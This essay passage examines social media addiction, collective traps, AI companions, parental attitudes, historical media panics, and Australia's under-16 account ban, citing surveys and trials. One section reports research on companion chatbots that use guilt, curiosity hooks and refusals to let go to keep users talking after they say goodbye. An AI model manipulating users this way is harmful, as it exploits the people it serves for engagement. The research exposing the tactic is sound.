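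The critic has a better point about well-being. The paid group's overall well-being rose slightly, mainly because they could concentrate better, but the researchers found no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. At least over a few weeks, the unwanted minutes seem to have harmed people's attention more than their happiness. The experiment took place before short videos spread across the platforms, and it included only adults, so unwanted use could be higher now, especially among teenagers.

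### Is "addiction" the right word?

Economists and clinicians mean different things by addiction. Allcott and colleagues define it as a habit, in which using something today increases use tomorrow, combined with failing to follow one's own plans. Social media use met both conditions in their experiment. Clinicians also look for serious harm. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but not social media addiction.

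Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, summarised the dispute over social media addiction in a newsletter quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion article critical of recent lawsuits against the platforms. Some researchers argue that the diagnosis is justified because compulsive users lose control, feel something like withdrawal, and continue despite harm. Others reply that the evidence relies on people's own reports, that nobody has replicated key findings, and that many heavy users show no real impairment unless they already had other problems.

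The phone records in the 2020 experiment partly answer the complaint about self-reports, because they show that people used their phones less when they could restrict themselves in advance. But the records can't show whether anyone's life was impaired, and other results from the experiment support the sceptics. The paid group gave up nearly an hour a day for about $2.33, so many people could cut back for a modest reward. In a questionnaire, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, such as checking their phone as soon as they woke up, so having one such sign is not much use for identifying an illness.

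Nesi would reserve the word "addiction" for the small number of people who can't stop even though their use severely damages their lives. That seems right for diagnosis, but people can have a habit they don't endorse without being ill. A woman who spends 48 minutes a day on a feed against her own plans hasn't accepted that use, even though she doesn't need a diagnosis.

Allcott and colleagues also distinguish addictive features from engaging ones. Both increase use, but an engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more of the product in future, while an addictive one makes them want to restrict it. The same test would work for a wire. Allcott and colleagues say researchers need to do more work on telling the two kinds of feature apart.

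### Users who would pay to shut the product down

Someone can follow all their plans and still wish a product didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such people among American college students. In 2023 they asked students how much money they would want to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked the students to value deactivating as part of a larger study in which the other participating students at their university would also leave.

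| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted for leaving when the researchers also ask the others to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for this | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, or collective trap. A person in the trap chooses to use a product while other people use it, but would be better off if nobody used it.

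The average TikTok answers show how this can happen. If a world where the others have left too is worth zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, since the student would pay $24 for everyone to leave. Being the only one to leave is worth $55 less, or −$79, so the student stays, although both options are worse than having no TikTok. In general, if *a* is the value of using the product while others use it and *b* is the value of staying off it while others use it, a person is in the trap when *b* < *a* < 0.

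The self-control experiment can't detect use driven by fear of missing out. A student with this fear may plan to spend an hour on TikTok, spend exactly an hour there, and have no use for a time limit. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would prefer a world without their platform why they stayed, and the most common reason was fear of missing out. The students are in a similar position to the people in Weijers's survey who were more willing to enter an experience machine once their families had gone in.

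The trap also affects estimates of how much people benefit from social media. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States. They cite estimates that individual platforms give their users far larger benefits, worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. But Bursztyn and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the benefit, because it measures how much people would want to be paid to leave while everyone else stays, and part of that sum compensates them for being left out.

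The exact numbers are uncertain for several reasons. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined probably liked the apps more. The researchers never ran the mass deactivation, because they would have needed two-thirds of the students at a university to join. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, compared with the 60% who would pay for the others to leave it for a month.

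However, students who answered the same questions about map apps wanted to keep them, even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up. General hostility to phones therefore doesn't explain the results. On any of these measures, a large minority of the students on TikTok and Instagram were using something they wished would go away.

Allcott and colleagues suggest that AI-generated content may make other users less of a reason to stay on a feed, since a feed that generates its own videos relies less on people to supply them. If so, fewer people would stay only because their friends were there.

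### How many people use AI companions

AI companions depend even less on what a user's friends are doing. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than apps built for companionship.

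Randomised trials give little support to the idea that AI companions cure loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups didn't differ in loneliness or social health.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-year university students. For two weeks, some texted a student they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and left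 students in a less negative mood than journaling did. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people also need to give support, which they can't do with a chatbot.

Isolated people might benefit more from AI companions than students, who can find company fairly easily. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 people and found no clear effect on loneliness, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed older adults in Guangzhou and found that those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human ties. Among the users, those who depended on it more were lonelier, but a survey at one point in time can't show whether the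 dependence or the loneliness came first.

Time spent with a chatbot raises the same problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent the most time on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial loneliness and sociability. But participants chose how long to chat, so a bad month could have led people to chat longer. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

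### Attachment without much enjoyment

Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a chatbot's language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned each participant one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions acted as if they had emotions and personal experiences and were invested in the relationship.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also became sadder when conversations ended, particularly with the warm versions, and felt less understood. Those who had used a warm version intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, the warm versions had not measurably improved emotional or social health.

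Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting that grows while liking declines, the pattern that Berridge found in rats. About 23% of participants individually showed this pattern, while 45% had liking and wanting that rose together. Many of the 23% would have shown it with a cold chatbot too. About one additional person developed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters.

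Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by how sad participants felt when conversations ended. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can feel sad that something enjoyable is ending without being dependent on it. Participants' stronger intention to seek companionship supports the researchers' interpretation, but they may not act on that intention.

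Developers often train these systems on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. A developer who relied on those ratings would overestimate how much people would enjoy a warm companion a month later.

### Staying after saying goodbye

Some companion apps pressure users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp used an AI model to play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, and had it say goodbye after a few messages. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies were manipulative, for example by appealing to the user's guilt or curiosity. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, produced none, so companies can evidently build companions that don't manipulate users into staying.

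To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep talking.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 | 3.6 |
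| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the ordinary farewell, but enjoyment didn't explain any of the increase. Curiosity made people stay to hear the "one more thing", and anger made them answer the pushier messages. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In three-quarters of these, people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. A minute spent trying to leave without being rude adds as much to a company's engagement figures as a minute spent enjoying the chat.

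In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app, so a company that uses them to keep people on it longer may lose customers later.

Whether people keep using something once nobody is paying or pressing them is better evidence of acceptance. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 62% of follow-up survey respondents in the word-game group said they had kept playing, while only 22% in the Replika group said they had kept chatting. In the UBC trial, students who had texted another person were also more likely to continue than those who had used the chatbot. Most people in these trials evidently felt no strong need to keep using an AI companion.

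But researchers had recruited those participants, and people who seek out a companion themselves may become more attached. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, 439 answered again about a year later, and a quarter of those had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. They may have spent less time with friends because of the companion, or kept talking to it because they already had few friends.

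## What parents object to and how far they act on it

We might expect parents to be stricter about their children's use of feeds and AI companions than adults are about their own, because a child may live with the result for much longer. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* (2025) reports that 80% of surveyed American parents with a child aged 12 or younger thought social media would do their child more harm than good, while 3% thought the reverse. But 62% of those with a child under two said the child watched YouTube, up from 45% in 2020.

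### What worries parents

Parents worry about harm to health and schooling, lost skills and friendships, manipulation by companies, the falseness of the experience, and losing their own place in the child's life.

Parents' most common objections are about health and safety. Among the parents in Pew's survey who didn't let their child use a smartphone, 88% gave inappropriate content as a reason. More than 80% also mentioned the child's safety, harm to development and too much screen time.

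Parents' worries about schooling are less consistent, because they also think screens can teach children. Of parents whose child used a smartphone, 69% said they allowed it partly because it helped the child learn. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) describes a survey of parents with children aged 8 or younger in which 55% of those whose child had used AI thought it had made no difference to the child's understanding of schoolwork, and only 5% thought the effect was mostly negative. A company can therefore turn this objection into a selling point by adding lessons to its product.

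Parents worry more about what AI might do to friendships. BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,000 British parents feared AI toys could replace real friendships or emotional connections. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media for families, found that nearly two-thirds of parents expected AI toys to cut into older kinds of play, such as drawing, building with blocks and going outside. Parents must object to more than lost time, because few complain when a child spends all afternoon reading alone instead of playing outside with friends.

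Manipulation may explain part of the difference. Common Sense Media concluded that companies design AI toys to create emotional attachment, and that some use subscriptions to exploit it. If a six-year-old loves a toy that stops talking when the subscription ends, her parents have to keep paying or let her lose it. In the organisation's poll, 79% of parents were concerned that it would be difficult to set limits on these toys, and 83% were at least moderately concerned about the collection of personal information.

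More than half of the parents in that poll didn't want AI toys or devices to act as friends or provide emotional comfort, although nearly one in five did. This is the closest the surveys come to Nozick's example of children who are happy only because they are deceived. But a parent could refuse a toy friend simply because it might say something inappropriate, as Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' replies in its tests to be inappropriate for children. BSI also found that only 46% of parents thought their child could tell an AI from a human, so many children might not realise that the friendship was artificial.

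Parents may also mind being replaced. Nominet's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026) found that 52% of British parents and carers worried about their child relying heavily on AI for emotional support or personal problems, while 41% of young people thought AI could be a great source of such support. In the University of Cambridge's *New report calls for AI toy safety standards*, the researcher Dr Goodacre warns that young children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult. If the toy then misreads them, they get no comfort from either. Some parents would presumably also be hurt if a toy comforted their child well enough to replace them. One parent in a Pew focus group felt guilty about even fifteen minutes on a tablet because "that's time we could spend together".

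Parents can have these worries without objecting to pleasure. In a survey of parents of teenagers by Pew Research Center (2026), about eight in ten were comfortable with their teenager using chatbots to look up information, and about two-thirds with using them for fun or entertainment, but parents generally did not accept their use for emotional support or casual chat. Most would let a chatbot entertain their child as long as it doesn't replace a person. A parent with that view might object less to a mild mood implant than to an AI friend, though nobody in these surveys was choosing an implant.

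### What parents allow

Pew's figures show how quickly parents' resistance weakens as children approach their teens.

| Child's age | Has own smartphone | Uses TikTok | Uses AI chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5 | 8% | 6% | Not asked |
| 5 to 7 | 12% | 10% | 3% |
| 8 to 10 | 29% | 16% | 7% |
| 11 to 12 | 57% | 37% | 15% |

Most parents of young children act on their objection to social media, at least with TikTok. YouTube is the big exception, since 85% of the children watched it, but many parents may think of it as television.

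Parents are less hypocritical about phones than the figures suggest. Although 68% of parents said children should be at least 12 before having their own smartphone, 26% thought a younger age was acceptable, which is close to the 29% of eight- to ten-year-olds who had one. Some of the 11- and 12-year-olds with phones had also reached the age most parents approve of.

Other surveys suggest that children start earlier. Morning Consult (2026), a polling company, reported that only 13% of children aged 10 to 12 and 27% of those aged three or under had no access to social media. The second figure implies that nearly three-quarters of babies and toddlers had some access, which is plausible only if "access" includes watching videos on a parent's phone. The figures therefore don't measure how many parents have let a child open an account.

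Parents of small children often use screens to get through the day. Among parents whose child used a smartphone, 65% of those with a child under 5 said one reason was to calm the child down, compared with 34% of those with an older child. A parent with three other children and a full-time job told Pew that turning on the television was the first thing they did to keep some of their sanity. Most parents whose child under 2 watched YouTube at least sometimes watched with them, so not all of this viewing replaces a parent's attention.

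About half of lower-income parents whose children used smartphones said they allowed this in order to calm the child down, compared with 35% of upper-income parents. A family that can pay for a babysitter or an after-school club can refuse more easily.

In Pew's survey, 86% of parents had rules about screens, but only 19% of all parents surveyed said they kept to them all the time, and 55% most of the time. Parents' own habits make it harder to set limits. One parent said it would be hypocritical to use social media while forbidding it to their children.

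The evidence on AI toys is harder to interpret. BSI found that 50% of parents had bought their child an AI toy or learning device, and 47% thought their child would be better off growing up without AI. The two groups may barely overlap, so these figures don't prove that any parents acted against their beliefs. BSI also counted some tablets as AI devices. A more informative finding is that 54% were likely to let a child use an AI toy unsupervised, while 46% were likely to let a child go alone to the local shops or park. Parents who think the street is dangerous may see an AI toy as the safer choice.

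Some parents don't get the chance to refuse because they don't know what their children are doing. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenager did. In a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media (2026) found that more than four in ten had never talked with a parent or guardian about AI safety.

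### When other families give in

Parents are more likely to follow families that allow something than families that refuse. In Pew's survey, 30% of parents whose child used a smartphone said one reason was to stop the child feeling left out, while only 16% of those who didn't allow one said other parents' refusal was a reason. CMOtech UK describes a survey for a telecoms business in which 48% of parents had felt pushed by other families into buying an internet-connected toy. Many of them apparently regretted it or at least wanted a break, since 57% of parents had hidden such a toy or restricted its use.

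Parents may feel this pressure partly because they overestimate how lenient other parents are. When Pew asked parents to compare themselves with other parents they knew, 39% thought they were stricter about screens and 26% thought they were less strict. If parents judged one another accurately, we would expect those shares to be closer. So some parents probably give in to keep up with families who are stricter than they think.

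But a child without a phone can miss out if the other children arrange everything by phone. Some students stayed on TikTok for the same kind of reason, even though they would have paid for everyone to leave. A parent, however, is deciding for a child and can't easily tell how much the child would lose.

### Radio, comics and television

Earlier generations of parents raised many of the same objections to things that now seem harmless. In 1935 the head of an American child study association warned that radio was worse than previous media because "no locks will keep this intruder out". Another writer of the period complained that radio came into people's homes and captured their children before their eyes.

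Orben (2020) argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that such fears follow a cycle. A new product spreads, and people link it to whatever already worries them about the young. Politicians take up the concern and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory for applying what they learned about the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

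Orben's cases differ in how the resistance ended. Resistance to radio faded mainly because habits changed. Americans owned about 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 a paediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She thought they were more nervous, slept worse and were in poorer health, although nervous children may have been drawn to frightening stories. Worry about radio has almost disappeared, and Orben thinks many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio dramas instead of using their phones.

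In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comics contributed to children's maladjustment. He compared children to plants, saying that a good gardener sprays the whole field instead of looking for the fault in each sick plant. According to Orben, his work was instrumental in passing laws that restricted what comics could contain. Teenage aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games, music lyrics and YouTube. Its persistence suggests that comics were never the main cause, but it doesn't show that every worry about them was wrong.

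Scientists had evidence fairly early that fears about television were exaggerated. Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues found that it neither made children more aggressive nor dominated their lives. This did little to reassure critics, and an American task force still named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour. As late as 1989, an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned doctors not to play down television's effects just because good statistical evidence was lacking. Families got used to television anyway. In Pew's survey, 82% of parents with a child under two said the child watched it, up from 63% in 2020.

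Orben concludes that people stopped worrying in each of these cases because they moved on to a new worry, not because evidence calmed them. If that is right, a parent's objection to AI toys may last only until something stranger comes along. People who grew up with a product are also likely to see it as a normal part of childhood when they become parents.

But Orben's examples are all media that society ended up accepting. Society turned against cigarettes, as Graham's story about his parents' ashtrays shows, and resistance grew as people learned more. A feed can also adapt when a child loses interest, whereas a radio station broadcast the same drama to every child. The history is a good reason to doubt that parents' alarm will last, but a weaker reason to think that they are wrong.

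Orben also notes that if people wait for clear evidence of a technology's harms, society has usually built so much around it by then that controlling it is slow and expensive. One parent in Pew's focus groups felt she had no choice about the internet, because all her daughter's school assignments were online.

### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

Parents and young people have taken their complaints to court. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reported in early June that the companies had asked for a new trial or a ruling setting aside the $6 million verdict. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's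 *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

Meta and YouTube both appealed the verdict in July, so a higher court could still reverse it (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A New Mexico jury also found against Meta in a separate case.

Six million dollars is a small sum for companies this large. The Los Angeles case matters more as a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge how similar lawsuits might go. If many more plaintiffs win, the companies will have a strong financial reason to change their products.

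The verdict doesn't settle the dispute among researchers over whether heavy use is an addiction, and it isn't clear evidence that parents want to refuse these products. Someone can sue a carmaker over faulty brakes and go on driving. Successful lawsuits might lead companies to add stopping points to feeds and send fewer notifications, and parents might then allow the feeds more readily. BSI found that 91% of British parents thought a recognised safety mark for AI toys would be important. BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in that result, but it suggests that many parents want a safer toy rather than no toy.

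### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia has gone further by requiring large social media platforms, since 10 December 2025, to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, but platforms that systematically fail to comply risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the government announced plans in June to double the maximum fine.

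*Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the first results from the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator. Researchers surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents shortly before or around the start of the ban, and again about three months later.

| | Before | Three months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used one in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
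| Children who thought most others their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what others allowed | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents who worried that their child would be left out | 27.7% | 28.4% |
| Parents who supported the ban | 68.6% | 68.1% |

About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the ban still had at least one. Of the children with accounts at the second survey, half said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Others had got past the age check with make-up or someone else's ID.

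Of the children who kept accounts, 10.9% said a parent had helped them get round the restrictions, which is about one in twenty of all the children surveyed. So it seems that few parents helped their children evade the ban. But only 4.1% said that a parent had reported an account and the platform had left it up. We don't know how many parents successfully reported accounts, so we can't tell from these figures whether more parents helped children keep their accounts or tried to have them removed.

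Beliefs changed more than behaviour. Children became noticeably less likely to think that everyone else was on social media, though nearly as many still used it. Parents felt less pressure to conform, particularly those with children aged 10 to 12. These are the changes we would hope to see if a ban can help families escape a collective trap. But parents worried as much as before that their own child would be left out, and there was no comparison group of similar families without a ban.

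Parents also became less aware of their children's social media use. Among children who had used it in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23% to 33%. Some parents may have assumed the law had dealt with the problem. One parent told the researchers that their child had deleted the apps and then gone back to them "sneakily behind our backs".

The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the ban's first year. This is larger than earlier figures but harder to interpret, because one child may have had several accounts and some children opened new ones after losing the old. In December 2026 the regulator was still investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat were complying. Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's highest court,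 where a government lawyer defended it in November as a modest and justified limit on political expression.

Other governments haven't waited for the outcome. According to Smalley (2026), in *Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16 accounts*, dozens of countries and the European Union have adopted social media bans for minors or are working towards them, and Britain plans one for under-16s. The present revolt therefore looks likely to last longer than the complaints about radio, because a law stays in force until it is repealed, even if people lose interest. But governments also restricted comics, and people still stopped worrying about them.

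The Australian regulator's list of ten restricted platforms included no services that are mainly chatbots, and limits on AI companions for minors have developed separately. In January 2026, California's Senate unanimously passed a bill to prevent chatbots from exposing children to sexually explicit material and sent it to the state Assembly, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). The bill would still allow a chatbot to be a child's closest friend. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) goes much further, recommending that nobody under 18 use AI companions and no child aged 5 or under use AI toys.

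### Families that refuse together

Parents can also try to change social norms without a law. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign that Orben mentions, asks parents to promise not to give a child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. The promise takes effect once ten families in the same grade have signed.

A hypothetical class of twenty families shows why such a threshold could help. Four families would refuse phones whatever the others did, six would refuse if at least six other families did, and ten want phones. Without a pledge, the six see only four families refusing, so they buy phones. If all ten potential refusers sign a pledge, each of the six sees that nine others have signed, so all six refuse too.

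The agreement can survive losing three of those six families. If a fourth gives in, the remaining two see only five others refusing, so they give in too, and the class is back to four families refusing. A pledge can therefore look stable for years and then collapse within a term. There seems to be no good published evidence on how many families keep these promises until eighth grade, and that can't be inferred from the number of signatures.

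The Amish have refused a much wider range of technology for generations, and most of their children stay in the church. An Amish teenager without a smartphone has many friends who don't have one either, and the church can enforce its rules in ways that a group of school parents can't. People are free to leave, so their refusal is at least partly a choice, although leaving can mean losing much of the life they grew up with.

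However, some Amish business owners already use mobile phones, so staying in the church doesn't necessarily mean avoiding screens. The Amish also need somewhere to live by their own rules, and Frischmann and Selinger's Experience Machine n.0 would leave them nowhere because it would cover the whole Earth.

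## Whether the resistance would outlast brain devices and AI help

Most of the parents' objections are about harm to a child's health, skills or friendships, so they could weaken if better technology reduced that harm. Machines could do the work and look after bodies and children, so that someone who spent all day absorbed in pleasure would neglect nobody ("machine care"). Or an implant, a drug, an AI tutor or an AI companion could improve a person's mood or ability while they went on living in the ordinary world ("enhancement").

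### Which objections would go

| Objection | With machine care | With enhancement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incapacity | Remains, but is no longer dangerous | Mostly gone |
| Neglect of dependants | They are safe and fed, but may miss the person | Mostly gone |
| Falseness | Remains | Gone for a mood implant, but not for a companion that fakes affection |
| Outside control | Worse | Worse |
| Loss of effort | Worse | Depends on what the device rewards |

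Machine care best answers the objection that a wirehead would starve. If a robot had fed Niven's Owen Jennison and exercised his legs, he would have lived, which would satisfy anyone who objected only to the starvation. But he still couldn't have done anything, and Nozick's worry about people in tanks would remain, because it didn't depend on their going hungry.

Children are harder to provide for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that AI could become superhuman at child care too, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. A patient robot might well look after a girl better than a father who spends his days wireheading. But she may still want her father, and the better the robot is, the less anyone will insist that he stop.

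Enhancement leaves the father at home and able to pay attention. A mood implant also needn't deceive him, whereas an AI companion may act as if it has feelings.

Neither brain devices nor AI help reduces outside control. Someone who depends on machines for food, company and a good mood has a lot to lose if the owner raises the price. The supply can also fail without anyone meaning harm. Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Unique Opportunity to Personalize Deep Brain Stimulation for Severe Opioid Use Disorder* (2026) describes a young man with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens that had helped keep him off opioids for years. When he developed a serious infection, his doctors had to remove the device that powered the electrodes, and his cravings returned. The cravings subsided after the doctors restored the current.

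### One child, four offers

Suppose a company offers a woman four products for her eight-year-old son, who is quiet, reads badly and has few friends. None of the products requires surgery or damages his health.

The first is a pleasure wire, with machines to feed and wash him for life. He would be safe and feel wonderful, so her remaining objection is that he would never learn to do anything or become anyone in particular. She might also object that he could never make the choice for himself. An adult who takes the wire at thirty can compare it with thirty years of other experience, but this boy would have hardly any. The wire would close off nearly all the options he might want as an adult. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents shouldn't close off such options.

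An immersive world would give a child adventures and companions. He could learn a lot there, including how to read, lose gracefully and settle an argument. The main objection is that the world is false, but this is much weaker if he knows that he's in a simulation and the other players are real children. Many parents already allow a mild version when they let a child play online games with his cousins. The objection is much stronger if the companions are characters that a company designed to keep him there.

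The AI tutor gives him praise, points and small surprises when they are most likely to keep him reading. These rewards are engineered, but they leave him with a skill he can use elsewhere. The danger is that he'll read only for the points. In a 1973 experiment, psychologists promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing, and these children later drew less in their free time than children who had expected nothing. His mother could therefore check whether he reads when the tutor is off, and the company could reduce the rewards as he improves.

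The last offer is an implant that modestly lifts his mood, a small version of Pearce's higher set-point. He could still make friends and be disappointed by a bad test result. But his mother might worry that he'd stop telling her when other children were unkind to him, or that she was treating shyness as an illness. If he were severely depressed, she would have much more reason to agree.

A rough way to compare the four is to ask what he would have left if the company went bankrupt when he was eighteen. After ten years on the wire, he would have almost nothing except a memory of pleasure. The immersive world might have given him some skills and, if the other players were real, some friends. The tutor would have taught him to read. With the implant, he would still have whatever he had done while in better spirits, but his mood would drop and he would never have learned to cope with that.

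Most mothers would probably accept the tutor, limit time in the immersive world and refuse the wire, but they would disagree with each other about the implant. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have asked parents to choose among offers like these. If it's right, removing the health risks would change some answers much more than others.

### When nobody needs to do anything

The case for the tutor depends on the boy having some use for reading. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a future in which the boy might have none. AI development has gone well, and society has reached what Bostrom calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

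In a review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. Shallow redundancy means machines have taken over people's jobs. Bostrom thinks people could manage this by developing a culture of leisure, with education in sport, art, conversation and other things worth doing for their own sake. Deep redundancy means people have no practical reason to make an effort even in their free time. Tiny robots could keep a person fit while they slept, so nobody would need to exercise. AI-directed brain editing could add knowledge and skills, so nobody would need to study.

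Brain implants could then make even leisure redundant by supplying the satisfaction without the activity, as The Independent reports in an article about Bostrom. If a woman climbs hills because she enjoys the view and the tiredness afterwards, an implant could give her both in bed. This is wireheading with every practical objection removed, since she has no job to lose, machines are looking after her children, and her muscles won't waste.

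Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He thinks such lives could be full of pleasure and beauty, and that AI could give people engaging challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. He also considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life requires producing something of value in the world. People in a deep utopia couldn't do that if machines did everything better. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and he develops a theory of meaning in which that can be enough for a meaningful life.

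Some people would find all this too easy. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that technology could also supply the feeling of meaning, so nobody would have to feel bored or empty. These people would still suspect that the feelings were mistaken, because "wireheading feels like cheating". That complaint makes more sense on Nozick's view than on a hedonist's.

One of Bostrom's suggestions seems to hold up better than the others. Arena Magazine describes it as a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs a particular person to do something. Say a girl wants her father to teach her to swim. A robot would teach her faster, but she wants to learn from him, so only he can give her what she wants. But Bostrom also supposes that human nature has become fully malleable. If the girl's wishes are as easy to change as her father's, someone could edit her to be equally happy with the robot. A person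 who thinks that would be a loss must value the relationship for itself, and not only because it satisfies her wish.

Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so we can't tell whether the pleasures would make up for the missing purpose. The complaint is fair, and it also affects the prediction about whether people would still refuse the wire. People who refuse it today can give practical reasons without deciding what they ultimately value, but they would have to decide in Bostrom's world.

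But care from machines might also make the wire less tempting. Some of the people most drawn to engineered pleasure have been ill, lonely or in pain. If machines ended poverty and cured most diseases, fewer people would want to escape their lives, and people who refused the wire would give up less comfort than a poor or sick person does now. So making the wire harmless wouldn't necessarily lead more people to accept it.

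### Devices that reduce craving

The most advanced reward devices are designed to help people resist an addiction. *Rewiring reward in addiction* (Levin-Carrion, Riestra and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to treat addiction by operating on the brain. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in which surgeons put electrodes in the nucleus accumbens on both sides of the brain in 12 people with severe alcohol use disorder. The share of days on which the patients abstained rose from 28% to 56% after six months and 74% after eighteen.

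Some patients had their stimulators switched on later than others. Those who started earlier did better while neither they nor the researchers knew whose stimulators were on, which is evidence of a real effect. But everyone eventually received stimulation, so there is no untreated group to compare with the eighteen-month figure. In a separate group of eight people addicted to heroin, five stayed abstinent for more than three years. Levin-Carrion and colleagues conclude that the treatment is plausible but unproven. King's College London describes Brain-PACER, a British study of people with severe alcohol or opioid addiction, as the first major multicentre trial of the method.

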